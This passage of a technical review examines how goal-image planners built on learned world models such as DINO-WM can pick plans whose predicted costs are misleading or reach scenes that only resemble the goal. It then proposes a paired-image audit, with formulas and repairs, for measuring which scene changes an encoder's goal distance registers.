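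This alone wouldn't make a longer search harmful, because under these assumptions the plan chosen from 1,000 still has a lower real cost, on average, than the plan chosen from 10. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that the chosen plan's expected real cost exceeds the lowest available by at most $2\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ for $N$ plans, which is about $8.5\sigma$ for 9,000. But their theorem assumes a fixed set of candidates, and the cross-entropy method keeps moving to new ones. A predictor tends to make larger errors on actions unlike the recorded ones it learned from, so a longer search can reach plans whose costs the predictor badly underestimates.

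Inaccurate predictions can also make a planner favour gambles. A predictor trained on squared error outputs the average of the possible next embeddings, a limitation that Terver and colleagues acknowledge, though their simulated tasks have predictable outcomes. Suppose a hard push leaves the cup on the shelf, matching the goal, half the time and otherwise drops it on the floor, at a squared distance of 4 from the goal. The predictor outputs the midpoint of the two embeddings, at a squared distance of 1, while the true average squared distance is 2. The planner would therefore choose the hard push over a gentle one that reliably stops the cup short, at a squared distance of 1.5.

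Longer search makes look-alike scenes more common only when a change the encoder ignores helps to match something it registers. Suppose the encoder ignores a vase on the counter, and one plan in 100 breaks the vase by sweeping the arm across the counter. If those plans also bring the cup closest to its position in the goal image, the best of 10 random plans breaks the vase about 10% of the time, and the best of 1,000 almost always does. If breaking the vase didn't help to place the cup, the chance would stay at 1% however long the search.

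### Look-alikes in older image classifiers

The most direct evidence for look-alikes comes from 2018 and 2019 work on image classifiers. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built a classifier that loses no information until its last step, when it keeps one score per class and ignores everything else. Its ImageNet error rate was 29.5%, similar to that of some common networks. They could replace an image's content entirely without changing any of its 1,000 class scores. An ordinary network had the same weakness, though its scores matched only approximately.

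They blame the usual training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to name the class but not for using the rest. To fix this, they add a second classifier that tries to name the class from the ignored part of the network's output. Training the main network to make this classifier fail moves the class evidence into the part used to name the class. They prove that this works if the change to the pictures doesn't make the ignored part more informative about the class, and if a further condition on how the two parts combine also holds.

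Jacobsen (2019) reports in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that classifiers trained to withstand small pixel changes were more likely than classifiers without that training to miss changes that altered what the picture showed. An encoder trained to ignore image edits might also miss such changes, but the experiment did not test one.

Goal-image planning should produce fewer look-alikes for two reasons. DINO-WM compares 75,264 numbers instead of 1,000 class scores, so fewer scenes should match on all of them. And the researchers could change any pixel, while a robot can only produce scenes its movements lead to.

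Robots have found scenes that only look like the goal when a classifier supplied their reward. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) describes training a classifier to tell goal images from other images and rewarding the robot according to the classifier's output. If the classifier learns from a fixed set of examples, the robot can learn to produce scenes that the classifier wrongly accepts. In 2018, Justin Fu and colleagues had proposed adding the scenes the robot visits to the classifier's training data as failures. The 2019 method instead asks a person to label a few of those scenes, so nobody has to list every kind of failure in advance.

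Both remedies depend on a classifier that can still learn. If the classifier uses a frozen embedding that is identical for two scenes, more labels won't help it tell them apart. A planner like DINO-WM doesn't use this feedback, so its goal distance stays the same however many bad results a person sees.

### Look-alikes with DINOv2 and similar encoders

The closest recent cases come from experiments that removed prediction error. Sakib and colleagues' planner, whose goal distance mostly tracked the robot's arm, failed to move objects even with the real simulator. Mylonas and Spyropoulos found misleading I-JEPA distances between two rooms without using a predictor. Their planner, which did use a predictor, reached the goal in 21 of 25 trials when the ball started in the goal's room and in 6 of 25 when it started in the other room. These failures come from poor weighting in the goal distance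 and from misleading distances along the route. Neither study found an encoder that gave the failed scene and the goal the same embedding.

Jia and colleagues provide evidence that planners rarely end up in scenes that look like the goal but have hands or objects in the wrong positions. They built short tasks in Meta-World and carried out the actions the planner chose. The goal distance computed on the actual final image separated successes from failures with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When a success and a failure from the same task were paired, the success had the lower distance 98% of the time. In a simulated kitchen, the scores were 0.89 and 0.97 for two world models trained on real-robot recordings.

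*IMWM* (2026) reports a similar result for a planner with perfect predictions. When its candidates included plans that reached the goal, the goal distance almost always ranked one of them first. The planner still failed some episodes because its search hadn't found a plan that reached the goal.

But these studies judged success only by the benchmark's rule. In the Meta-World and kitchen tests, the hand and the object had to end within 5 cm of their goals, so a plan that broke a vase on the way would have counted as a success. The planners also searched using an imperfect predictor. A better one would remove false predictions, but it would also help planners more reliably find scenes that only look like the goal.

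### Gradient descent through the predictor

Because the predictor is a neural network, a planner can calculate how a small change in each action would change the predicted goal distance and adjust all the actions at once. This *gradient-based planning* needs far fewer forecasts than sampling. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 50 unseen maze runs with DINO-WM. Gradient descent steadily lowered the predicted distance, but the real distance did not fall with it. The cross-entropy method lowered both, with almost no gap between them.

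One of the two remedies tested runs the planner's own action sequences in a simulator, records where they really lead, and trains the predictor on the results. The other trains the predictor on recorded steps, with small changes to the actions and embeddings chosen to make its errors large. The table shows success rates when the planner replans from new images.

| Task | Gradient descent, original predictor | After training on simulated outcomes | After training on hard cases | Cross-entropy method |
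|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Maze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reach | 42% | – | 76% | 66% |

Training on simulated outcomes of the planner's own actions helped only in the maze and didn't shrink the gap between predicted and real distance, which suggests that a lack of such data wasn't the predictor's main problem. Training on hard cases did shrink the gap, and it also made the predicted distance change more smoothly with the actions. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that smoothness matters more than extra data. Their planner then matched or beat the cross-entropy method on these tasks in about a tenth of the time.

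Gradient descent can do poorly even when the forecasts are accurate, though. Terver and colleagues found that it was among the best methods on Meta-World, where moving straight towards the goal works, but very poor on mazes and walls, where it gets stuck at points that no small change improves.

### Sampling planners lose plans they had found

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested whether sampling protects a planner from false forecasts, as the cross-entropy method's small gap in the maze suggested. They carried out the plan after each round of the search. On 148 problems from DINO-WM's two-room Wall task, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after the usual 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted distance kept falling.

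They then counted the problems that the search had solved in some round and checked how many its final plan failed. The results for the cross-entropy method include LeWM and the models that Terver and colleagues released, called JEPA-WM:

| World model and task | Solved in some round | Failed by the final plan | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | 122 | 64 | 52% |
| LeWM, Reach | 137 | 64 | 47% |
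| LeWM, moving a cube | 152 | 25 | 16% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | 104 | 15 | 14% |
| LeWM, two rooms | 165 | 12 | 7% |
| DINO-WM, Push-T | 46 | 0 | 0% |
| DINO-WM, Maze | 50 | 0 | 0% |

The last row shows that the two studies are consistent, because Tian and colleagues found no losses on the maze where Agrawal and colleagues found sampling robust. On Wall, another sampling planner did worse than the cross-entropy method, losing 68% of its solved problems with DINO-WM and 32% with JEPA-WM.

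The Wall result with DINO-WM, the most dramatic figure, mostly reflects a mistake in the training data. The dot moves two units per unit of action in the pictures but only one in the stored positions. The predictor learned both rates, and the search found plans with actions that were too large. Correcting the positions and retraining raised success from 39% to 82% and cut the share of lost problems to 5%. The predictor's validation error had looked normal, so anyone using it to choose a planner would have missed the mistake.

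The optimizer's curse implies that predicted cost becomes a less reliable guide to real cost as a search continues. Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from individual rounds of the Wall search. In round 10, 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their real costs. By round 20, only 44% did.

It is also hard to tell from the predictions which plans will fail. The predicted distance to the goal was about as low for failed plans as for successful ones, and the predicted final embedding was usually as close to the training data as the embedding of a real image. The best of the scores computed from the predictions separated failures from successes at 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on the cube task, where 0.5 is chance.

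In the proposed remedy, a small network estimates the total movement in each block of five actions from the predicted embeddings, and the planner adds a penalty when this estimate differs from the movement it planned. The network estimates only the total because many sequences of five actions connect the same two scenes. The penalty raised success from 39% to 76% on Wall and from 64% to 79% on the cube task. It brought no significant gain on planners that had lost few problems, and on Push-T with JEPA-WM success fell from 67% to 52%. Designers would therefore need to run the round-by-round test before adding the penalty.

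Jia and colleagues use another method to separate false forecasts from incomplete searches. For each failed task, they compare the predicted cost of a known solution with the predicted costs of the candidates the search tried. On Push-T with DINO-WM, the known solution had a lower predicted cost in 29 of 34 failures, so the search had missed a plan with a better score under the goal distance. On Meta-World, the known solution did not have a lower predicted cost in any of the 67 failures. Its predicted cost was 0.58, compared with 0.32 for the planner's choices, although its real cost was 0. Quadrupling the search on Meta-World lowered the predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks, but the number of successes went from 45 to 43.

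### How much room short, cautious planning leaves

Defenders of goal-image planning can reply that careful planners rarely get far enough from their data for scenes that only look like the goal to be a problem. These planners forecast only a few steps, replan often, sample actions like those in the recordings, and compare patch grids instead of single vectors.

Short forecasts limit prediction errors, which can grow exponentially with the number of steps. When the distance to the goal on Push-T was doubled, the predicted cost favoured the wrong plan in half of DINO-WM's failures. But forecasts that stop well short of the target fail for another reason. In the test by Alrasheed and colleagues with a target 20 steps away, the learned predictor did about as well as the real simulator (40% against 41%), so prediction errors are unlikely to be the cause. Without new images, planning 30 steps ahead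 succeeded more often than planning 5 steps ahead (36% against 23%), so the benefit of looking further ahead outweighed the added errors.

Replanning from new images corrects many false forecasts. On Wall, the cross-entropy method with 10 rounds of search succeeded 54% of the time with its first plan and 88% after a second. Tian and colleagues' penalty then added only one point. On the cube task, however, the penalty raised success from 70% to 81% even with replanning. Replanning doesn't help with look-alike scenes, because a new image of the look-alike is also close to the goal and nothing prompts the robot to move. It also can't undo irreversible damage, such as a broken vase.

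Keeping plans close to recorded actions has the clearest support. For each of 168 new Meta-World tasks, Jia and colleagues retrieved the 30 recorded action sequences that matched it best. Averaging those sequences, without using the world model, solved 127 tasks. Using DINO-WM to choose among the same 30 solved 84, and using JEPA-WM solved 87. But on Push-T, where the path must be precise, averaging solved 44 of 96 episodes, while a search with DINO-WM that started from the recorded sequences solved 80. The retrieval also needs the hand's final position. Without it, averaging solved only 13 of the 168 Meta-World tasks.

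Limiting each action to its recorded range is a weaker form of the same idea. It cut the share of lost problems on Wall from 52% to 37% but left it at 16% on the cube task, where the search had combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the predictor got wrong. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) combines such limits with a decoder that checks whether the predicted final state also matches a numerical description of the goal.

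There is less evidence that patch grids protect against look-alike scenes. They plan better than single vectors in DINO-WM, but the model that lost the most problems on Wall also used a patch grid. None of these experiments ran a long search on real outcomes and then checked the parts of the scene that the success rule leaves out, so they provide little evidence about how often a planner would find a look-alike with a broken vase.

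## How to test which scene changes a goal distance registers

A designer can test whether a broken vase would change the goal distance by comparing two photographs, without running a planner. One shows the counter with the vase whole, and the other shows it with the vase in pieces. The distance between their embeddings is the penalty for breaking the vase. If it is close to zero, the goal lacks a constraint to keep the vase intact. The designer can repeat the comparison for every scene factor before the robot moves.

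### A paired-image audit

1. List the scene factors that could differ between the goal picture and the end of the task. Include those the designer hopes the encoder ignores, such as the light, the tablecloth and the robot's own arm, as well as those the user would mind, such as a fallen person.
2. Photograph or render the goal scene twice. Then make one more picture for each factor, changing only that factor.
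3. Encode all the pictures and compute their distances from the goal picture, using the same layer, patches and formula as the planner. Call the result for factor $k$ $D_k$.
4. Divide each $D_k$ by $D_{\text{task}}$, the distance for the smallest displacement of the task object that matters to the user.
5. Compare each $D_k$ with the predictor's error.

The distance between the two pictures of the unchanged scene measures the effect of camera noise. If a factor's $D_k$ is no larger than this distance, the encoder is effectively invariant to that factor.

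The last step needs some recorded runs. For pairs of similar plans, take the difference between their predicted distances, subtract the difference between their real ones, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the result. Suppose this error follows a bell curve around zero. If one plan ends in the goal scene and another ends in the same scene with factor $k$ changed, the planner ranks them correctly with probability $\Phi(D_k/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. That is 98% when $D_k=2\sigma$, 84% when $D_k=\sigma$ and 54% when $D_k=\sigma/10$. A difference far below the predictor's error therefore has almost no effect on planning. (The odds are worse after a long search, which tends to pick out plans with flattering errors.)

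In the hypothetical kitchen, we can recover the weights 1, 4, 0.25 and 0 from the pictures. Suppose the user would accept a cup less than 5 cm out of place, and $\sigma$ is 0.5. If the embedding shifts in proportion to the cup's displacement, a 5 cm error adds a quarter as much as a 10 cm error.

| Change from the goal picture | Squared distance | Divided by the 5 cm cup error | Chance of ranking it correctly |
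|---|---|---|---|
| Cup 5 cm out of place | 0.25 | 1 | 69% |
| Cup 10 cm out of place | 1 | 4 | 98% |
| Lamp off | 4 | 16 | over 99% |
| One extra bowl | 0.25 | 1 | 69% |
| Person fallen | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The lamp counts 16 times as much as the smallest cup error that matters, so the planner will almost never get the lamp wrong. It will misjudge a 5 cm cup error almost a third of the time, and it will do no better than chance on the person. Sakib and colleagues computed the same kind of ratio between the robot's hand and the object it had to move, for encoders including V-JEPA 2.

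### The local formula

Let $s$ be the list of scene parameters in the goal scene (the cup's position, the lamp's brightness and so on), and let $h(s)$ be the embedding of a picture of that scene. The *Jacobian* $J$ is a matrix whose $k$-th column says how fast the embedding moves as parameter $k$ changes. For a small change $\delta$, $h(s+\delta)\approx h(s)+J\delta$, and so

$$\lVert h(s+\delta)-h(s)\rVert^2\approx \lVert J\delta\rVert^2=\delta^\top J^\top J\,\delta .$$

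The paired pictures already give an estimate of $J$. Column $k$ is the embedding of the picture with factor $k$ changed, minus the embedding of the goal picture, divided by the size of the change. This takes one goal picture and one changed picture per factor, so $n$ factors need $n+1$ pictures. The diagonal entries of $J^\top J$ are the weights of the single factors. The off-diagonal entries measure how much two factors move the embedding in the same or opposite directions.

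The eigenvector of $J^\top J$ with the largest eigenvalue is the combination of changes that the goal distance penalises most for a given size of $\delta$, so it is the first place to look for an unwanted constraint. The eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue is the combination penalised least, and if that eigenvalue is zero, small changes along it add nothing to the distance. In the kitchen, with each row of the original example as one unit, the first eigenvector is the lamp (4) and the last is the person (0).

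The eigenvalues and eigenvectors depend on the units used for each factor. If the designer measures the cup's position in metres instead of centimetres, its column grows a hundredfold and the cup's position may become the top eigenvector, although the encoder is the same. The designer can avoid this by measuring each factor in units of the smallest change the user would care about. The eigenvalues for factors the user cares about equally ought then to be about the same size.

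The formula also holds only for small changes. A lamp that is either on or off has no small changes, and the distance for a misplaced object can stop growing once the object has moved off its old patches. For a planner that sums absolute differences, as V-JEPA 2-AC does, the corresponding approximation is $\lVert J\delta\rVert_1$, which has no eigenvectors but still gives a weight for each single change.

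### Testing two changes at once

The kitchen's weights add up only because its factors move the embedding in perpendicular directions, and real factors may overlap. In an encoder that tracks brightness, for example, a white cup brightens the patches it moves into, and switching off the lamp darkens them. Let $d_{\text{cup}}$ and $d_{\text{lamp}}$ be the two differences from the goal embedding. If the shifts add,

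$$D_{\text{both}}=D_{\text{cup}}+D_{\text{lamp}}+2\,d_{\text{cup}}\cdot d_{\text{lamp}} .$$

Suppose the dot product is −1 for a cup that has moved 10 cm to the left. The formula then predicts a distance of $1+4-2=3$ for a picture with both changes, and the designer should take that picture to check. Suppose the distance really is 3 and the robot can't reach the lamp switch. With the lamp off, the distance is 4 when the cup is in its right place and 3 when it is 10 cm to the left, so the planner will put the cup in the wrong place. Testing each factor alone would find the right weights but miss this problem. If the measured distance is 5 instead, the shifts don't add, perhaps because the encoder responds differently to the cup in the dark. The planner will then prefer the cup in its right place.

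Twenty factors make 190 pairs. Computing the dot products takes no extra pictures, so a designer can compute all 190 and photograph only the combinations whose dot products are large.

### An early template and what it found

Ericsson and Gouk (2021) measured invariance in a similar way in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* They trained three copies of one network with MoCo, the contrastive method that Xiao and colleagues also used. One copy learned from the usual edits, one only from crops and flips, and one only from colour changes, greyscale and blur. They then used cosine similarity to compare embeddings of the same object or scene under real changes, so a score of 1 means complete invariance.

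| Real change | Usual edits | Crops and flips only | Colour and blur only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint (objects) | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Spotlight moved (objects) | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Colour of the light (textures) | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Exposure | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

Invariance to an artificial edit mostly carried over to the real change that resembles it, and networks that gained one kind of invariance lost some of the other. The spotlight row is an exception, because the network trained on colour edits was the least invariant to a moved spotlight and the one trained on crops was the most. Ericsson and Gouk explain that the room was so dark that the spotlight lit only part of each object, which makes the object seem to move. A lamp that lights one end of a counter is more like that spotlight than like a change of exposure, so this result gives some support to the earlier suspicion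 that training on colour edits doesn't stop such a lamp from changing a goal distance.

Their measure can serve as an audit if it uses the raw distance, as the planner does. They instead divided the embedding by its spread in every direction before comparing pictures, which overstates faint features, as in Pendharkar's comparison.

### Rendered scenes

In a real kitchen, it is tedious to change one factor while keeping everything else still, and it would be wrong to push a person over for a photograph. A renderer can easily produce images of both kinds of change. *PUG* (2023) introduced several image sets made with a video-game engine, including one with 215,040 images that combine 70 animals with 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera angles. *MAPS* (Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues, 2026) supplies 2,618 objects and a program that renders them on demand while continuously varying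 nine factors of camera, light and background. Continuous control suits the local formula because the user can choose the size of each step.

*PUG* also tests whether a factor moves the embedding in the same direction in every scene. For example, a penguin and a cat are each pictured in a village square and then in a restaurant. Subtracting each animal's first embedding from its second gives a difference vector, and the cosine between the two vectors is 1 if the new background moved both embeddings in the same direction. Across the image embeddings of nine models that match pictures with text, the average cosine was 0.78 for backgrounds, 0.15 for textures and 0.06 for sizes, so the direction of the size effect depended almost entirely on the animal.

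Published figures for the encoders that planners use mostly measure something other than distance:

- In *PUG*'s classification test, DINOv2 named the object correctly in 43.1% of pictures where size varied, 30.9% where the background varied and 6.1% where the strength of the light varied, against 84.5% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Light was the worst factor for all eleven models. A classifier can fail because the embedding moved a long way or because it moved a short way across a boundary, so these figures don't give a weight.
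- Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian (2026), in *PoseBench*, tested whether pictures of an object at similar rotations have similar features. They compared 31 pretrained networks on 125 objects, each rendered from 162 directions. On real photographs, the smallest DINOv3 (21 million parameters) did better than the largest DINOv2 (1.1 billion).
- *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) found DINOv3 the most stable under changes of viewpoint in a test of labelling object parts, followed by DINOv2 and DINO.

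The *PoseBench* comparison also matched each patch to the most similar patch anywhere on the object, whereas a planner compares patches in the same position. It is good evidence that DINO features register rotation, but it doesn't measure how a rotated cup's distance from the goal compares with a lamp's.

An audit on rendered pictures may not hold for a real room. Yeasmin and colleagues found that an intermediate layer carried the clearest information about rotation when the test pictures were rendered, but the best layer was deeper when the pictures varied more in appearance. A designer who chose a layer from renders alone might therefore pick the wrong one. Renders are safest for testing factors that can't be staged, with real photographs of the cup, the lamp and the tablecloth to check that both kinds of picture give roughly the same results.

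Carelessly made or chosen image pairs cause other errors. *Frozen Scenes, Shifting Winners* (2026), which studies automatic scores for computer-generated 3D objects, found that changing the background moved the scores least, by about 10%. But in 13% of the scenes viewed from above, the pictures meant to have different backgrounds were identical byte for byte. The paper also notes that a change in lighting or camera angle can alter what a person can see, so a large distance for a dark kitchen isn't necessarily a fault. A ready-made collection may also leave out the images that would reveal an encoder's sensitivity. *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* (2026) offers the same scenes in rain, snow, fog and darkness, but for those subsets it kept only scenes whose altered versions all had a DINOv3 similarity of at least 0.85 with the original. This is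 a sensible check on picture quality, but an audit of DINOv3 with these pictures would find it tolerant of snow because any scenes that scored lower had been removed.

An average over settings can hide a failure in one of them. Suppose a fallen person adds 2 to the squared distance in nine pictures taken by day and nothing in one taken at dusk. The average is 1.8, which looks safe, but the distance gives a robot working at dusk no reason to avoid the person. The audit should report the smallest distance over all the settings tested for factors the user cares about, and the largest for factors the encoder should ignore.

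### Looking for changes that nobody listed

A paired-image audit can only test the factors on its list. Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, argue that most ways of measuring invariance share this limit. They instead train a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step, to generate images from an embedding. They then generate many images from a single embedding, starting from different noise each time. Anything that stays the same in all of the images is probably in the embedding, and anything that varies is probably not. If the cup in a goal photograph appeared in a different place in every generated image, the goal distance would probably not register the cup's position.

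The drawings match their embeddings closely. Bordes and colleagues encoded the pictures drawn from DINO embeddings and compared them with 50,000 real photographs. The nearest photograph was almost always the original.

They used the method to test whether the invariance that training encourages ends up in the encoder or in the head that planners discard. Images generated from the encoder's output varied little, and even the animal's pose and size stayed the same. Images generated from the head's output varied a great deal. The encoder's output still recorded the background colours and whether the original was in colour or greyscale, while the head's output seemed to have lost both. This makes it more likely that an encoder trained to ignore colour can still tell the red cup from the blue one. However, the tests used ResNet-50 encoders trained with DINO and similar methods, not DINOv2 or its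 patch grid.

*Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023), which introduced I-JEPA, applies the same method to the I-JEPA encoder's output averaged over all patches. Testing a planner that compares patch by patch would require drawings made from the whole grid, because averaging can lose position information that the grid keeps.

A cup that stays in the same place in every drawing is weaker evidence about the goal distance than one that changes position between drawings, because the diffusion model, like a probe, can use a signal too weak to affect the distance. An untested remedy is to add noise about as large as the predictor's error to the embedding before drawing. The drawings would then show the range of scenes that the planner can't tell apart.

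Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made *model metamers* by starting from random noise and adjusting its pixels by gradient descent until a network's activations at a chosen layer nearly matched those for a real photograph. They then asked people to sort the resulting images into 16 categories. People did little better than guessing on metamers made from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. This held both for networks trained on labels and for networks trained to represent edited copies of a picture similarly. Training a network to withstand small adversarial changes to its input made its metamers easier to recognise, but never as easy as photographs.

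These networks have many invariances that people lack. This matters less for a robot, because no arrangement of cups and lamps produces an image of noise. A more useful search would change the scene instead of the pixels, looking through the scenes a simulator can render for the one the user would object to most while the goal distance stays below some limit. Galella and colleagues ran a similar search for another purpose, to check that each object was recognisable. An algorithm proposed settings for the nine factors, rendered them, and kept the best. With one of their classifiers, half the objects needed no more than seven rounds. Searching for bad scenes is harder, because somebody must decide how bad each one is. People could judge a few dozen candidates, much as they guide the search in *MAME*, a method for finding human metamers.

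### Repairs

The simplest way to drop an unwanted constraint such as the lamp is to remove its direction from the distance. The audit shows in advance how well this will work. If the lamp's difference vectors in two kitchens have a cosine of 0.78, removing the first kitchen's direction in the second cuts the lamp's squared distance there by $0.78^2$, or 61%, from 4 to about 1.6. At a cosine of 0.15, the cut is 2%. Removing the lamp's direction can also reduce the cup's weight. With the dot product of −1 used above, the weight of a cup 10 cm out of place falls from 1 to 0.75.

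A small trained network can make an encoder less sensitive to a factor whose direction in the embedding changes from scene to scene. In *Post-Training Augmentation Invariance*, Eikenberry, Liu and Lee (2025) add such a network to a frozen DINO and train it to make the output ignore a chosen edit. A linear classifier's accuracy rose from 71% to 94% on randomly rotated photographs and from 58% to 86% on noisy ones. The added network hardly changed the distances between unedited pictures, so the cup should still count about as much in the goal distance. When they trained the network with SimCLR's loss instead, a common way to train encoders from edited copies, it badly distorted those distances. They tested classification, not planning. A computer can also rotate a photograph to make training data, whereas teaching the network to ignore a lamp would take pairs of pictures of the same room lit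 and unlit.

Users can do something similar without any training by supplying several goal pictures. If one shows the shelved cup with the lamp on, another shows it with the lamp off, and the planner uses the distance to the nearer picture, the lamp adds no distance in either state. But ten factors with two states each would need 1,024 pictures to cover every combination. If the planner instead averages the squared distances, two pictures that differ in all ten factors can be enough. The average equals the squared distance to the midpoint of the two embeddings, plus a constant. When the factors move the embedding in perpendicular directions, both states of every factor are equally far from that midpoint. This would not work for a lamp with a dimmer switch, because the averaged distance is smallest when the lamp is at half strength.

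None of these repairs helps the fallen person, because any multiple of 0 is 0. The person needs a second source of information, such as a detector trained to recognise posture. A detector that watches the live camera can stop the robot, but it can't steer the search, because the planner scores predicted embeddings and the encoder has left the person out of them. To compare plans by what they would do to the person, the designer has to predict a second embedding $z'$ alongside the first and add it to the cost:

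$$C=\lVert \hat z_T-z_g\rVert^2+\beta\,\lVert \hat z'_T-z'_g\rVert^2 .$$

Suppose a fall adds 0.01 to the second distance and the designer wants it to count ten times as much as the lamp. Then $\beta$ must be 4,000, and it also multiplies everything else the second encoder registers, including its predictor's errors. So the second distance needs its own audit before anyone sets $\beta$.

Ericsson and Gouk's results suggest that two encoders can make up for each other's gaps. Probes recovered a spotlight's colour with an $R^2$ of only 0.22 from their network trained on colour edits, but 0.91 from the one trained on crops. Joining the two embeddings gave 0.90 and kept the first network's advantage at reading an object's position and rotation. Because these are probe scores, the designer would still have to measure how much each embedding contributes to the goal distance.

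The last resort is to retrain the encoder with an extra loss for the neglected factor. Levy and colleagues aimed such a loss at one photograph, and it helped the paired photograph too but weakened the features that competed with them for room. A loss that brings the person into the embedding might therefore remove the cup, so the second audit has to retest the factors that passed the first.
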